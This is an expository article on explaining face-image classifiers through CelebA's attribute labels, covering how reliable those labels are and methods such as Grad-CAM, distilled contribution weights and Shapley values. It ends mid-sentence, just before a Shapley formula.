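# Explaining face classifiers by appearance attributes with the CelebA dataset

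## The CelebA dataset and what it means to explain a classifier by attributes

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a category. Most are now neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that nobody set by hand. A large field of research tries to state in checkable terms what in a picture led to the answer. For pictures of faces, one branch of that research explains classifiers by attributes, which are nameable traits such as eyeglasses, blond hair, a smile or youth. This branch relies heavily on CelebA (short for CelebFaces Attributes), a dataset of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels.

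Suppose a network trained on CelebA labels a photograph of a young woman "attractive", and someone asks why. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, built a classifier for this label. Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers, each of which uses adjustable weights to compute new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. The last layer gives the picture x a score f(x), which the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) turns into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights so that p moves towards 1 on pictures labelled "yes" and towards 0 on the rest. Park and He started from a network already trained on general photographs and adjusted only its last layer. After training, the classifier labels a picture "attractive" if p is above a cut-off,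 commonly 0.5. The output to be explained is called the target.

One way to answer the question is with a heat map. In a late layer of the network, the activations form a stack of coarse grids over the picture. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the output depends on it, adds the grids together, and overlays the result on the photograph as patches of colour. Heat maps are still among the dominant forms of explanation for image classifiers, according to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), although researchers have repeatedly questioned how far people can interpret or trust them. When Park and He averaged the maps of the 64 highest-scoring pictures in each of four groups, the colour lay around the nose and mouth for young women and on the upper forehead for older men. The maps show where to look but, as Park and He note, do not identify the properties the network used. Around the nose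 and mouth, it could have responded to lipstick, a smile or the shape of the nose.

Some traits are hard to locate on a heat map. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduced a method called StylEx, points out that heat maps handle size and colour poorly, and that they mark which areas one might change without showing how. Attractiveness seems to be one of these traits. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014), which introduced CelebA, located the image regions that mattered for each attribute. The regions were small for bags under the eyes or a necklace, but spread widely over the picture for Attractive, Young and Male.

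An explanation by attributes would instead be that the network returned "attractive" because of the heavy makeup and the smile, and would have returned the opposite without them. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, compare both kinds of explanation for an age classifier that had returned "young" for a man and a woman. Grad-CAM highlighted the man's chin and the area around the woman's eyes, but gave no indication of what about them mattered. Bjøru and colleagues then edited the photographs. Adding glasses changed neither classification, while turning the hair gray was enough to change the man's to "old". They caution that the gray-haired pictures were of poorer quality, which may have contributed to the result, so an explanation by attributes also depends on the method used to edit the photographs.

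### Where the pictures and labels came from

The photographs in CelebA were in use before they had attribute labels. *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (2014) used them, under the name CelebFaces+, to train networks that decide whether two pictures show the same person. The set contains 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities, collected from the internet. Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, added forty yes-or-no attributes per image, about 8.1 million values in all, in a paper that circulated as a preprint in 2014 and appeared at a conference in 2015. They describe the labeling in a single sentence, which states that each image was given the forty attributes and five key points "by a professional labeling company". Park and He remark that the documentation gives little information on who assigned the labels, how they resolved ambiguous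 cases or how consistently they applied the categories.

The dataset's files list the attributes without grouping them. ESIEE's course page *face retrieval 1* sorts them by part of the face, and the table below regroups them by what an annotator would have had to decide.

| Kind | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Accessories | Eyeglasses, Wearing Earrings, Wearing Hat, Wearing Necklace, Wearing Necktie |
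| Hair | Black Hair, Brown Hair, Blond Hair, Gray Hair, Straight Hair, Wavy Hair, Bangs, Receding Hairline, Bald |
| Facial hair | 5 o'Clock Shadow, Goatee, Mustache, No Beard, Sideburns |
| Shape of face and features | Arched Eyebrows, Bags Under Eyes, Big Lips, Big Nose, Bushy Eyebrows, Chubby, Double Chin, High Cheekbones, Narrow Eyes, Oval Face, Pointy Nose |
| Skin and makeup | Heavy Makeup, Pale Skin, Rosy Cheeks, Wearing Lipstick |
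| Expression | Mouth Slightly Open, Smiling |
| Judgements of the whole person | Attractive, Male, Young |
| Quality of the photograph | Blurry |

Some CelebA attributes, such as wearing a hat, are either present or absent, but most divide a continuous quantity in two. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) criticise all the attributes on this ground except earrings, hats, necklaces and neckties. They argue that the dividing line for age, nose size or waviness of hair depends on the annotators and their instructions. MMLAB, the laboratory behind CelebA, later released *CelebA Dialog*, a version with graded labels for attributes such as Smiling. Annotators also disagree with each other. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), two people who independently labelled 1,000 of the pictures differed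 on eyeglasses in just 3 cases, but on some other attributes in at least 15% of cases.

The share of pictures labelled "yes" varies greatly between attributes. Yumi computed these shares from the dataset's label file in the blog post *Welcome to CelebA*, and they agree with the picture counts published by Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image datasets.

| Attribute | Pictures labelled "yes" | Share |
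|---|---|---|
| Young | 156,734 | 77.36% |
| Attractive | 103,833 | 51.25% |
| Male | 84,434 | 41.68% |
| Heavy Makeup | 78,390 | 38.69% |
| Eyeglasses | 13,193 | 6.51% |
| Bald | 4,547 | 2.24% |

These shares affect how to interpret accuracy, the percentage of pictures on which a classifier's output matches the label. A program that returned "not bald" for every picture would be right almost 98% of the time. The ordinary attribute classifier in *CASL* (2026) reaches 99.0% accuracy on Bald but still misses about a third of the pictures labeled bald. Attractive splits the dataset nearly in half, so accuracy on it is more informative. It has risen only from 81% for Liu and colleagues to 82% in *CASL*. The near-even split is also a practical reason to choose Attractive as a target, whatever one thinks of the label.

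Park and He trained a second classifier on only the 39 other labels of each face, without the pictures. It matched the Attractive label on 79% of 40,520 test pictures, within a few points of the networks that work from pixels. An explanation whose vocabulary (the set of attributes it may mention) consists of CelebA labels can therefore draw on attributes that together predict Attractive fairly well. But a network working from pixels may not rely on those attributes, since two systems can reach similar answers in different ways.

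Liu and colleagues divided the dataset by person. They used pictures of the first eight thousand people to train their networks, pictures of another thousand to train the final classifiers, and pictures of the remaining thousand to test the result. The official division follows the same plan. *SEMASIA* (2026) lists 162,770 pictures for training, 19,867 for validation (choosing settings) and 19,962 for testing. Because no celebrity appears in both the training and test pictures, a network cannot score well on the test by memorising the labels of particular people.

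The terms of use on MMLAB's official page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, allow non-commercial research only. They also state that the images come from the internet and that the laboratory neither owns them nor takes responsibility for their content or meaning.

### Early claims about nameable units

Liu and colleagues already tried to explain their own network in attribute words. They had first trained part of it to tell eight thousand people apart, without any attribute labels. For one unit (a single activation) in a late layer, they sorted face pictures into groups with high, medium and low responses and averaged each group into a mean face. The mean faces changed smoothly across the groups, and a human viewer could name what changed, such as gender or race. After further training on the attribute labels, more units could be named this way. The paper uses the most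 active units for one test picture to describe it as a lady with bangs, brown hair, pale skin, narrow eyes and high cheekbones.

To support this quantitatively, they ranked the units for each attribute by their weight in the final classifier and kept only the best. The top 10% of units retained 90% of the original performance, whereas a conventional set of hand-designed features needed more than 95% of its members to do the same. The top units differ from attribute to attribute.

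The figure is less impressive than it sounds if "performance" means plain accuracy. The network averaged 87% over the forty attributes, and 90% of that is about 78%. Going by Yumi's shares, a program that always gave the more common answer for each attribute would average about 80%. The paper may instead have used a measure that weights "yes" and "no" cases equally, as it does for a second set of attributes. Constant guessing scores only 50% on such a measure, which would make the figure more impressive. Naming units is also difficult. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, observe that a single filter in an image network usually responds to a mixture of several concepts, so the name a viewer picks may cover only part of what activates it.

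Liu and colleagues also studied how the attributes relate to each other. The network's last layer has a list of weights for each attribute, and they used a clustering algorithm to group these lists by similarity. The algorithm grouped Attractive with Heavy Makeup. They took this as a sign that the two attributes tend to occur together in the data, which is true, but the weights alone do not show whether the network uses makeup as evidence of attractiveness.

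### The trait, the label, the output and the explanation

Much confusion in this field arises because a word like "young" can refer to four different things. The first is the trait itself, a person's age on the day of the photograph. The second is the attribute label, the yes or no that an annotator gave after looking at the picture. The third is the classifier's output, a number computed from pixels. The fourth is the explanation, a statement about why the classifier produced that output, which may include "young" as one of the reasons.

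A classifier may return "old" for a photograph labelled Young. Liu and colleagues' network matched the Young label on 87% of test pictures, so it disagreed with the label, in one direction or the other, on about one in eight. The label may be wrong, perhaps because the woman in the photograph is 55 and the annotator guessed badly. Or the classifier may be wrong, perhaps because she is 25 with hair bleached nearly white. In both cases, the explanation should report what produced "old". If her bleached hair produced it, "gray hair" is the correct explanation even though the output is wrong. A list of the signs of youth in her face would explain the annotator's decision but not the classifier's.

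Researchers use the term faithfulness for the requirement that an explanation describe what the classifier actually responds to. *Explaining in Style* explicitly aims to explain what classifiers learn rather than the true label. Chen and colleagues withhold the correct answers from their explaining network because its task is to imitate the original network, even when that network is wrong.

The distinction also explains a result that otherwise looks like a tautology. Bjøru and colleagues found that their age classifier would return "old" for the man and the woman described earlier if the two were old. The first "old" is the classifier's output, and the second is an attribute set by editing the picture. The two can differ: for another woman, the classifier still returned "young" when the picture was edited to switch off Young but not to add glasses or gray hair.

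The Attractive label can't be checked against a record, as age can be checked against a birth certificate. Park and He treat the label as a record of annotators' subjective and socially formed judgements. On that view, a classifier that matches it perfectly has learned to predict the annotators' opinions, and an explanation of its output can be entirely faithful without revealing anything about what makes a face attractive.

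### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, and a global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour over many pictures. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) define both for the same method, which they tested on CelebA with Attractive and Male as targets. They hide the region of a picture x that shows the attribute, which gives an altered picture x′. The local score is M(x) − M(x′), where M is the classifier's probability for the target. The global score is the average local score over the 50 pictures that show the attribute most clearly, divided by the standard deviation of those scores so that attributes with erratic scores rank low. Averages can hide differences between groups. In Park and He's label-based classifier for all faces, Smiling generally counted towards Attractive, but when they trained separate classifiers for the two sexes,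 it counted towards Attractive for women and against it for men.

Several methods need altered pictures that look like real photographs, which they make with a generative model, a network that produces pictures from a list of numbers called a latent code. Denton and colleagues used a common type, the generative adversarial network. One network, the generator, turns random codes into pictures, while a second learns to tell those pictures from real photographs. The two are trained against each other until the generated pictures look convincing. A third network, the encoder, learns to turn a picture back into a code. A researcher can then encode a photograph, shift the code slightly and generate a new picture in which, ideally, the face has gained a beard but is otherwise unchanged. The more the other features change, the less reliable the resulting explanation is.

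The methods fall into several groups. Contribution scores divide a prediction among attributes, as Chen and colleagues do with a sum that approximates the network's score. To use concept directions, a researcher finds the direction in the network's activations that separates pictures with an attribute from those without it, then measures whether moving the activations in that direction raises the output. Counterfactual images, used by Denton and colleagues and in StylEx, show whether the output changes when an edit changes the attribute. Tokas and colleagues use a simpler, related method that covers the attribute up. Causal methods, such as that of Bjøru and colleagues, add a model of how attributes influence one another, so that making a person older also makes gray hair more likely. They then compute the probability that the change flips the classifier's decision.

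A last family of methods builds the explanation into the predictor. *DisFace3DNet* (Rao, Luximon and Zhang, 2026) predicts attractiveness ratings as a weighted sum of seven scores for facial shape, skin, hair, light, background, expression and pose, using a different dataset of 5,500 faces. The weighted scores add up exactly to the prediction, before a final step that keeps it on the rating scale. However, the approach requires training a new model, so it cannot explain an existing classifier.

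## How far the attribute labels can be trusted

Almost every method of explaining a face classifier by attributes depends on attribute labels. A researcher may use them to find pictures with a goatee, to compare the classifier's outputs for faces with and without one, or to train a network that adds one to a face. Wrong labels can make an explanation include an attribute the classifier doesn't use or omit one it does.

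How far labels can be trusted depends on three separate properties. Agreement between annotators is how often two people, working independently, give an attribute the same value for the same picture. Consistency across copies is how often two copies of one picture have the same value in a dataset. Accuracy is how often the labels match a stated definition, such as "a goatee is a beard confined to the chin". Labels can have the first two properties and still be inaccurate. For example, two annotators who both count chin stubble as a goatee will agree with each other and label every copy alike, but they will both be wrong if the definition excludes stubble.

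### Agreement between annotators

*Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* measured all three properties. Its comparison of two annotators on 1,000 pictures, mentioned earlier, addresses the first. The 3 disagreements over eyeglasses all concerned glasses pushed up onto the head, and most of the 14 over hats concerned scarves, visors and similar coverings. A written definition would settle such cases, but it is harder to see what definition would settle the 377 disagreements over Attractive. The annotators disagreed 490 times on Pointy Nose and 512 times on High Cheekbones, close to the 500 expected if each had tossed a coin for every picture.

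The annotators reached 95% agreement on only 12 of the 40 attributes, and that threshold is easy to meet when an attribute is rare. In CelebA, 2.24% of pictures are labeled bald. If two people each picked that share of the 1,000 pictures at random, they would disagree on about 44 and so agree on more than 95%. The real annotators disagreed on 18, which is 41% of the number expected by chance. If they also marked other attributes as present at about the same rates as in CelebA's labels, their disagreements come to about 2% of the number expected by chance for Eyeglasses and 75% for Attractive.

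### Consistency across copies of one picture

The same celebrity photograph often appears on several websites with different brightness or editing, and CelebA contains many such copies. The researchers used a face-recognition network to find very similar pictures of the same person, then removed by hand those that were merely alike. This left 5,068 pairs. They compared the labels within each pair and corrected for chance:

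inconsistency = N_differ / (2pq × N_total)

Here N_differ is the number of pairs whose labels differ, N_total is the number of pairs, p is the share of "yes" labels among the pictures and q is the share of "no" labels. Random labels would differ in a fraction 2pq of pairs, because either picture could be the one with the "yes". For Attractive, 5,650 of the 10,136 pictures have a "yes", so p is 0.557, q is 0.443 and 2pq is 0.493. Random labels would differ in about 2,501 pairs, and the actual labels differ in 482. The inconsistency is therefore 0.193, on a scale where 0 means perfectly consistent and 1 means random. The paper describes the denominator as the number of pairs expected to agree, but its published values can be reproduced only with the number expected to differ.

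| Attribute | Disagreements between two annotators, of 1,000 pictures | Copies with different labels, of 5,068 pairs | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 0.022 |
| Goatee | 16 | 79 | 0.130 |
| Bald | 18 | 25 | 0.084 |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.005 |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | 0.077 |
| Young | 169 | 190 | 0.097 |
| Heavy Makeup | 181 | 249 | 0.103 |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 0.193 |
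| Pointy Nose | 490 | 860 | 0.425 |
| High Cheekbones | 512 | 343 | 0.136 |

The two measures differ most for High Cheekbones. The two annotators agreed no better than chance, yet CelebA's own labels are fairly consistent across copies. Whoever labelled the dataset seems to have followed a stable rule, but it may not have been about cheekbones. The pattern is similar but weaker for Attractive, where the labels are fairly consistent but record a judgement that other people often do not share. The consistency figures may also overstate the labels' reliability, since one annotator could have labelled both copies.

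*Face Captioning Using Prominent Feature Recognition* (Lingenfelter, 2021) compared labels across different photographs of the same person. This is a reasonable test for face shape but a poor one for smiles or hats, which change between photographs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Male scored 0.98, Big Lips 0.73, Pointy Nose 0.45 and Oval Face 0.39.

### Accuracy against a definition

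*Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* estimates accuracy only for the 12 attributes on which annotators can agree. For each attribute, two people judged a sample of at least 500 pictures labelled "yes" and 500 labelled "no", and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. They judged that 57.4% of the pictures labelled Goatee showed no goatee and 43.4% of those labelled Bald showed someone who was not bald. The "no" labels for both attributes were wrong less than 1% of the time.

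Mouth Slightly Open has the opposite problem, with errors in 20.9% of its "no" labels and 1.6% of its "yes" labels. The paper's abstract reverses these two figures, but its table and main text give them as they appear here. In an independent check, Lingenfelter relabelled 400 pictures of each kind and found similar rates, with errors in 21.5% of the "no" labels and 1.3% of the "yes" labels.

The two checks differ more on necklaces. Lingenfelter found 25.5% of the "yes" labels wrong, while the earlier 12-attribute audit found 55.8%. CelebA has a full version and a cropped version, and cropping often removes the neck. Most of the gap arises because the 12-attribute audit judged the cropped pictures and counted a label as wrong if the necklace had been cropped out. In another 21.5% of Lingenfelter's pictures, the label was right but the necklace lay entirely outside the crop. Counting these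 as errors too brings the total to 47%, much closer to 55.8%. The stricter count is the relevant one for a classifier that sees only cropped faces.

In a third audit, reported in *MAAD-Face* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020), three evaluators judged 50 "yes" and 50 "no" pictures for each attribute. CelebA's labels matched their judgements 85% of the time overall. For Goatee, 94% of the "yes" labels were right, compared with 42.6% in the 12-attribute audit. That gap is too large to be chance with samples of 50 and 500 pictures. More likely, the two teams meant different things by "goatee", especially where the hair is short, which the 12-attribute audit lists as a source of ambiguity. Terhörst and colleagues warn that their figures reflect the evaluators' subjective opinions and are only indicators.

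The evaluators considered only 52% of the people labelled Young to be young, but they rarely judged anyone labelled not young to be young. CelebA's annotators apparently counted people as young up to a later age than the evaluators did. Lingenfelter estimated everyone's age with a separate network and found that a cut-off of about 34 years best reproduced the label, although the estimated ages of the two groups overlapped considerably.

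Lingenfelter found contradictory labels, such as both straight and wavy hair, in 6.78% of pictures. This count depends on how the labels are defined. A third of the pictures labelled Bald have a conflicting hair label, but in nearly all of these the label is Receding Hairline, which a less strict annotator might consider compatible with baldness.

The errors also follow patterns. Of the 102 pictures that Lingenfelter found wrongly labelled as showing a necklace, 100 were of women. All 56 pictures wrongly labelled as showing a necktie were of men, most of them in a collared shirt and coat. A network trained on these labels can learn the same mistake and predict a necktie wherever it detects a collar.

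### Finding and correcting the errors

Checking eight million labels by hand is impractical, so researchers have tried to find the wrong ones automatically. In *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a handful of CelebA attributes, including necklaces, neckties and beards, and tested it only on pictures it had not trained on. They scored each label, whether "yes" or "no", by the probability that the network gave it. They combined each picture's scores into one, with 80% of the weight on the lowest, and sorted the pictures by the result.

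Of the 100 most suspicious pictures, 67 had a wrong label, compared with 15 of 100 pictures chosen at random. The random sample gives an estimate of more than 30,000 mislabelled pictures in the whole dataset, but with a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 47,000. Lingenfelter reports errors in 34.3% of pictures, but that figure covers a set of seven attributes, including Mouth Slightly Open, which is wrongly labelled "no" in about 11% of pictures.

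Automatic detection works best on isolated labeling errors. If a network has learned from its training labels to predict a necktie whenever a collar is visible, it will give a good score to a false necktie label on a photo with a collar. Finding systematic errors like this still requires a person to check the labels against a definition of the attribute.

The most thorough correction so far covers a single attribute. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* defines an open mouth in detail, including awkward cases such as a cigarette between the lips. The researchers corrected a first batch of labels by hand and trained several classifiers on parts of it. They accepted the classifiers' labels where the classifiers agreed and a spot check found few errors, and they labelled much of the remainder by hand. In all, they examined 60,858 pictures by hand. The correction raised the share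 of mouths labelled open from 48.3% to 63.4%.

They then trained four networks on each set of labels. The networks trained on the original labels learned to reproduce the errors in them, so they matched the original test labels about 94% of the time but the corrected ones only 85% to 86%. Those trained and tested on corrected labels reached at least 95%. The researchers also compared average heat maps for one of the networks. The heat map was concentrated on the mouth after training on corrected labels, but showed no clear focus there after training on the original ones. Attributing the output of the network trained on the original labels to "an open mouth" would therefore have been misleading, even though it scored 94% on the original test labels.

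Written definitions help with facial hair too. In *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues reviewed the CelebA pictures labelled as having a beard and discarded a large fraction because they showed no facial hair. For the rest, they replaced CelebA's few labels with 22 more specific ones and defined the terms used. The chin area, for example, lies between vertical lines through the outer corners of the eyes. A new annotator who had read the definitions matched 94.05% of the labels on 1,000 pictures. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, since most of the 22 values are "no" for any given face.

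More recent work has mostly reused these corrections or worked around the problem. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) found that training on the corrected mouth labels improved a network's score on them by about 10%, and that the original errors correlate with Smiling, Blurry and High Cheekbones, which is further evidence that they are not random. *DiffInf* (Pal, Wang and Chellappa, 2026) repairs the pictures behind influential labelling inconsistencies instead of discarding them. *Face4FairShifts* (2025) uses a new set of faces, with at least three annotators per picture and a majority vote. Voting removes individual slips but not errors that most annotators share, such as counting stubble as a goatee.

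Datasets of other kinds of images have such problems too. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the validation images of ImageNet, the standard dataset for recognising objects, and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. They argue that no one can finish a job of that size in one pass, because problems with the definitions appear only during labelling.

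### Why high accuracy scores hide bad labels

Published attribute classifiers match more than 90% of CelebA's labels on average, which seems hard to reconcile with error rates like these. In *Improving Evaluation of Facial Attribute Prediction Models*, Lingenfelter and Hand argue that the usual performance measures are flawed. Always choosing the more common value for each attribute matches about 80% of the labels. In Lingenfelter's tests, a small standard network reached 91.7%, and it still reached 90.9% with nine tenths of its training pictures removed. The smaller training set hurt results most on rare attributes, where even a poor classifier scores well.

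Some researchers instead use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of "yes" pictures that a classifier finds and the share of "no" pictures that it rejects. This can also mislead. Suppose about 2% of the pictures show bald people, and a classifier finds all of them but also calls another 10% of the pictures bald. Its balanced accuracy is 95%, but fewer than one in five of its "bald" predictions are right.

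Lingenfelter and Hand recommend the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of true "yes" cases found) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Lingenfelter's network had F1 scores of 97.5 out of 100 on Eyeglasses and 82.8 on Attractive, but only 43.3 on Narrow Eyes, despite 87.7% accuracy there. F1 can be misleadingly high when "yes" is the common answer. A program that called everyone young would score about 86 on Young, so the network's 92.9 is less impressive than it looks. All of these measures compare a classifier with the labels, so they can't be used to check whether the labels are right.

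### Labels that go together

Even accurate labels are hard to use separately if they nearly always occur together. The first column of figures below gives the strongest correlations that Park and He report among CelebA's labels, excluding Attractive, on a scale from −1 to 1. The second column comes from *CAST*, in which Robbins, Zhou and colleagues calculated attributes for WebFace42M, a different face dataset.

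| Pair of attributes | CelebA labels | WebFace42M, calculated attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy Makeup and Wearing Lipstick | 0.802 | 0.934 |
| Wearing Lipstick and Male | −0.789 | −0.769 |
| Smiling and High Cheekbones | 0.683 | 0.830 |
| Heavy Makeup and Male | −0.667 | −0.675 |
| Chubby and Double Chin | 0.534 | 0.872 |
| Goatee and Sideburns | 0.513 | 0.944 |

Four of the six correlations are clearly stronger in the second column. This could be because the two columns cover different faces, or because attribute classifiers tend to exaggerate the correlations in their training labels. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined networks trained on a subset of CelebA. The correlation between the networks' predictions for lipstick and Male had an absolute value of 0.88, somewhat above the 0.789 for the labels across the full dataset. The heat maps for lipstick covered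 the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, and closely resembled those for Male. When these networks predict lipstick, they may largely be detecting whether the person looks like a woman.

Smiling probably explains the odd results for High Cheekbones. Lingenfelter found that 85.6% of the faces with this label are also labelled Smiling, compared with 48.2% of all faces. A smile raises the cheeks, and annotators who responded to that would label copies of a picture consistently without recording anything about bone structure. The nose labels also seem to reflect something other than the nose itself. Men are 2.9 times as likely as women to have the label Big Nose, but in a random pair of one man and one woman, the man's nose covers more of the picture only 54.3% of the time.

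### What label error does to an explanation

Suppose a classifier responds strongly to goatees: its average output is 0.9 for faces with one and 0.1 for faces without. The true gap is 0.80. A researcher who can't see which faces really have goatees compares the pictures labelled "yes" with those labelled "no". By the 12-attribute audit, 57.4% of the first group have no goatee and 0.96% of the second group do. The averages become:

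- labelled "yes": 0.426 × 0.9 + 0.574 × 0.1 = 0.441
- labelled "no": 0.0096 × 0.9 + 0.9904 × 0.1 = 0.108

The measured gap is 0.33, less than half the true gap, although the classifier is the same. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b, where a is the share of "yes" labels that are wrong and b is the share of "no" labels that are wrong. The table applies this formula to all 12 audited attributes.

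| Attribute | "Yes" labels wrong | "No" labels wrong | Share of the true gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% | 97% |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.2% | 96% |
| Wearing Hat | 5.8% | 1.1% | 93% |
| Mustache | 9.6% | 7.1% | 83% |
| Gray Hair | 17.0% | 3.8% | 79% |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 1.6% | 20.9% | 78% |
| Wearing Earrings | 17.0% | 8.1% | 75% |
| Wearing Necktie | 30.0% | 1.0% | 69% |
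| No Beard | 1.2% | 39.2% | 60% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% | 56% |
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% | 42% |
| Wearing Necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% | 39% |

A ranking of attributes by measured gap would therefore place eyeglasses above goatees even if the classifier responded equally to both. Anyone who knows the error rates can divide by the last column to recover the true gap, but the result depends on whose definition of a goatee the classifier follows. With the error rates implied by Terhörst and colleagues' evaluators, the gap of 0.80 would shrink only to 0.69.

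The formula also assumes that the mislabelled faces are otherwise typical of their true group. The faces wrongly labelled as wearing neckties break this assumption. A classifier that responds to collars would give those pictures high outputs too, so the measured effect of neckties would include part of the effect of collars. Labelling errors that follow a pattern can therefore create an apparent effect as well as weaken a real one.

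Label errors distort an explanation when they affect the attributes used in it. A faithful explanation describes what the classifier learned, right or wrong, so errors in the target's own labels don't make the explanation less accurate.

The eyeglasses and hat labels can be used in explanations as they are, and so can the Male label if it is read as a record of how annotators perceived a face. The goatee, baldness and necklace labels are usable only after relabelling or correction for known error rates. Smiling, Wearing Lipstick and Heavy Makeup are labelled fairly consistently, but each is so closely correlated with another attribute that comparing labelled groups cannot show which of the two the classifier uses. Pointy Nose, Oval Face and High Cheekbones are the least trustworthy labels, because two careful people cannot agree on which faces have them. The claim that a classifier called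 someone attractive because of a pointy nose therefore has no definite meaning that could be checked.

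## Dividing a prediction among attributes

A contribution score is the part of a classifier's output that an explanation credits to one attribute. If a network gives a face a probability of 0.9 for "attractive", an explanation might credit 0.35 to heavy makeup and 0.25 to youth. The remaining 0.3 is the baseline, the explanation's starting value before it accounts for any of this face's attributes. The baseline is often the classifier's average output over many pictures.

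The scores in this example satisfy a condition that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, list under the name completeness:

sum of the contribution scores = output for this picture − baseline

Completeness gives the scores a common unit, so a score of 0.35 represents 0.35 of probability. The scores that Tokas and colleagues compute by covering part of a face lack this property. Covering the mouth hides both lipstick and a smile, so each attribute can receive the full drop in output, and the two scores can add up to more than the whole prediction. Tokas and colleagues advise users to compare the attributes' ranks rather than their values.

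Completeness does not determine how much each attribute receives, since 0.6 can be split between two attributes in infinitely many ways. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of dividing a prediction relies on assumptions, such as what to compare the picture with and what it means for a feature to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

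### A second network that learns the weights

Chen and colleagues obtain contribution scores by training a second network to imitate the first. The first is a standard image network trained on CelebA to score all 40 attributes. They pick one attribute as the target and use the other 39 as the vocabulary:

ŷ ≈ α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + α₃₉y₃₉ + b

Here ŷ is the target's score before its conversion to a probability, yᵢ is the network's score for attribute i, αᵢ is a weight and b is a constant. Attribute i contributes αᵢyᵢ, so an absent attribute can contribute too. If the network detects no goatee, the goatee score is negative, and a negative weight makes its contribution to "attractive" positive.

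The second network computes a new set of 39 weights for each picture, because the first network may rely on different attributes in different faces. The researchers train the second network to reduce the squared difference between the weighted sum and ŷ. Training one network on another's outputs is called distillation.

The 39 weights have to match only one number, so many different sets of weights can fit. Suppose the target's score is 2 and the network scores both makeup and smiling at 1. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all reproduce the target exactly. Chen and colleagues found that the second network tends to give weight to only a few attributes, which they call bias-interpreting.

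To prevent this, they add a prior, which is a rough initial estimate of each weight calculated from inside the first network. All 40 attribute scores depend on a shared layer of 4,096 activations. To find the prior weight for makeup, for example, the researchers calculate the effect of nudging these activations in the direction that raises the makeup score fastest. They then divide the change in the target's score by the change in the makeup score. Training penalises weights whose overall pattern departs from the prior. The penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of passes through the training data, so it has the most effect early on.

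They tested the method on four targets that describe the whole face. Entropy measures how evenly the contributions are spread over the attributes, so a low value means that a few attributes account for most of the total contribution.

| Target | Accuracy of the original network | Accuracy of the weighted sum | Average error of the sum, as a share of the score's range | Entropy without the prior | Entropy with the prior |
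|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 81.5% | 74.9% | 9.6% | 3.158 | 3.225 |
| Heavy Makeup | 92.3% | 88.9% | 6.4% | 3.098 | 3.205 |
| Male | 98.7% | 97.7% | 5.2% | 3.177 | 3.280 |
| Young | 88.3% | 82.0% | 8.8% | 3.136 | 3.192 |

The prior made little difference on faces. If the entropies use natural logarithms, the contributions to Attractive were as spread out as an even split among about 24 attributes without the prior and 25 with it. In a parallel experiment on animal pictures, which used 256 units inside a network as the vocabulary, the same calculation gives about 47 units without the prior and 170 with it.

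A wide spread also does not prove that an explanation is correct. If the original network relied on three attributes, an explanation that shared the credit among 25 would be wrong, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only an indirect measure. They used a better measure for the animals, switching off the units for one body part and recording how far the score fell. By this standard, the prior cut the average error of the contributions from 0.164 to 0.089. They report no such check for faces. The difficulty is general. *CE-FAM* (2025), which describes a later method for scoring concepts, evaluates its contributions only by eye because there are no correct values to compare them with.

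The weighted sum fits worst for Attractive, where it loses 6.6 points of accuracy. Chen and colleagues interpret this shortfall as information that the 39 attributes cannot express, but that is doubtful because the weights can vary from picture to picture. The second network could in principle match any target score with a single attribute by setting its weight to ŷ/yᵢ, so the shortfall also depends on how well that network learned its task.

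### Shapley values

A different approach starts from rules for fair division. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide a team's earnings among its members, and researchers now apply it to predictions by treating the attributes as the team members. In an invented example, a classifier's output for "attractive" is 0.3 with neither makeup nor youth, 0.5 with makeup alone, 0.4 with youth alone and 0.9 with both. The amount an attribute adds depends on whether it is added first or second, so the method averages over both orders.

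| Order | Makeup adds | Youth adds |
|---|---|---|
| Makeup, then youth | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Youth, then makeup | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.6, the difference between 0.9 and the baseline of 0.3. For n attributes, the general formula is:

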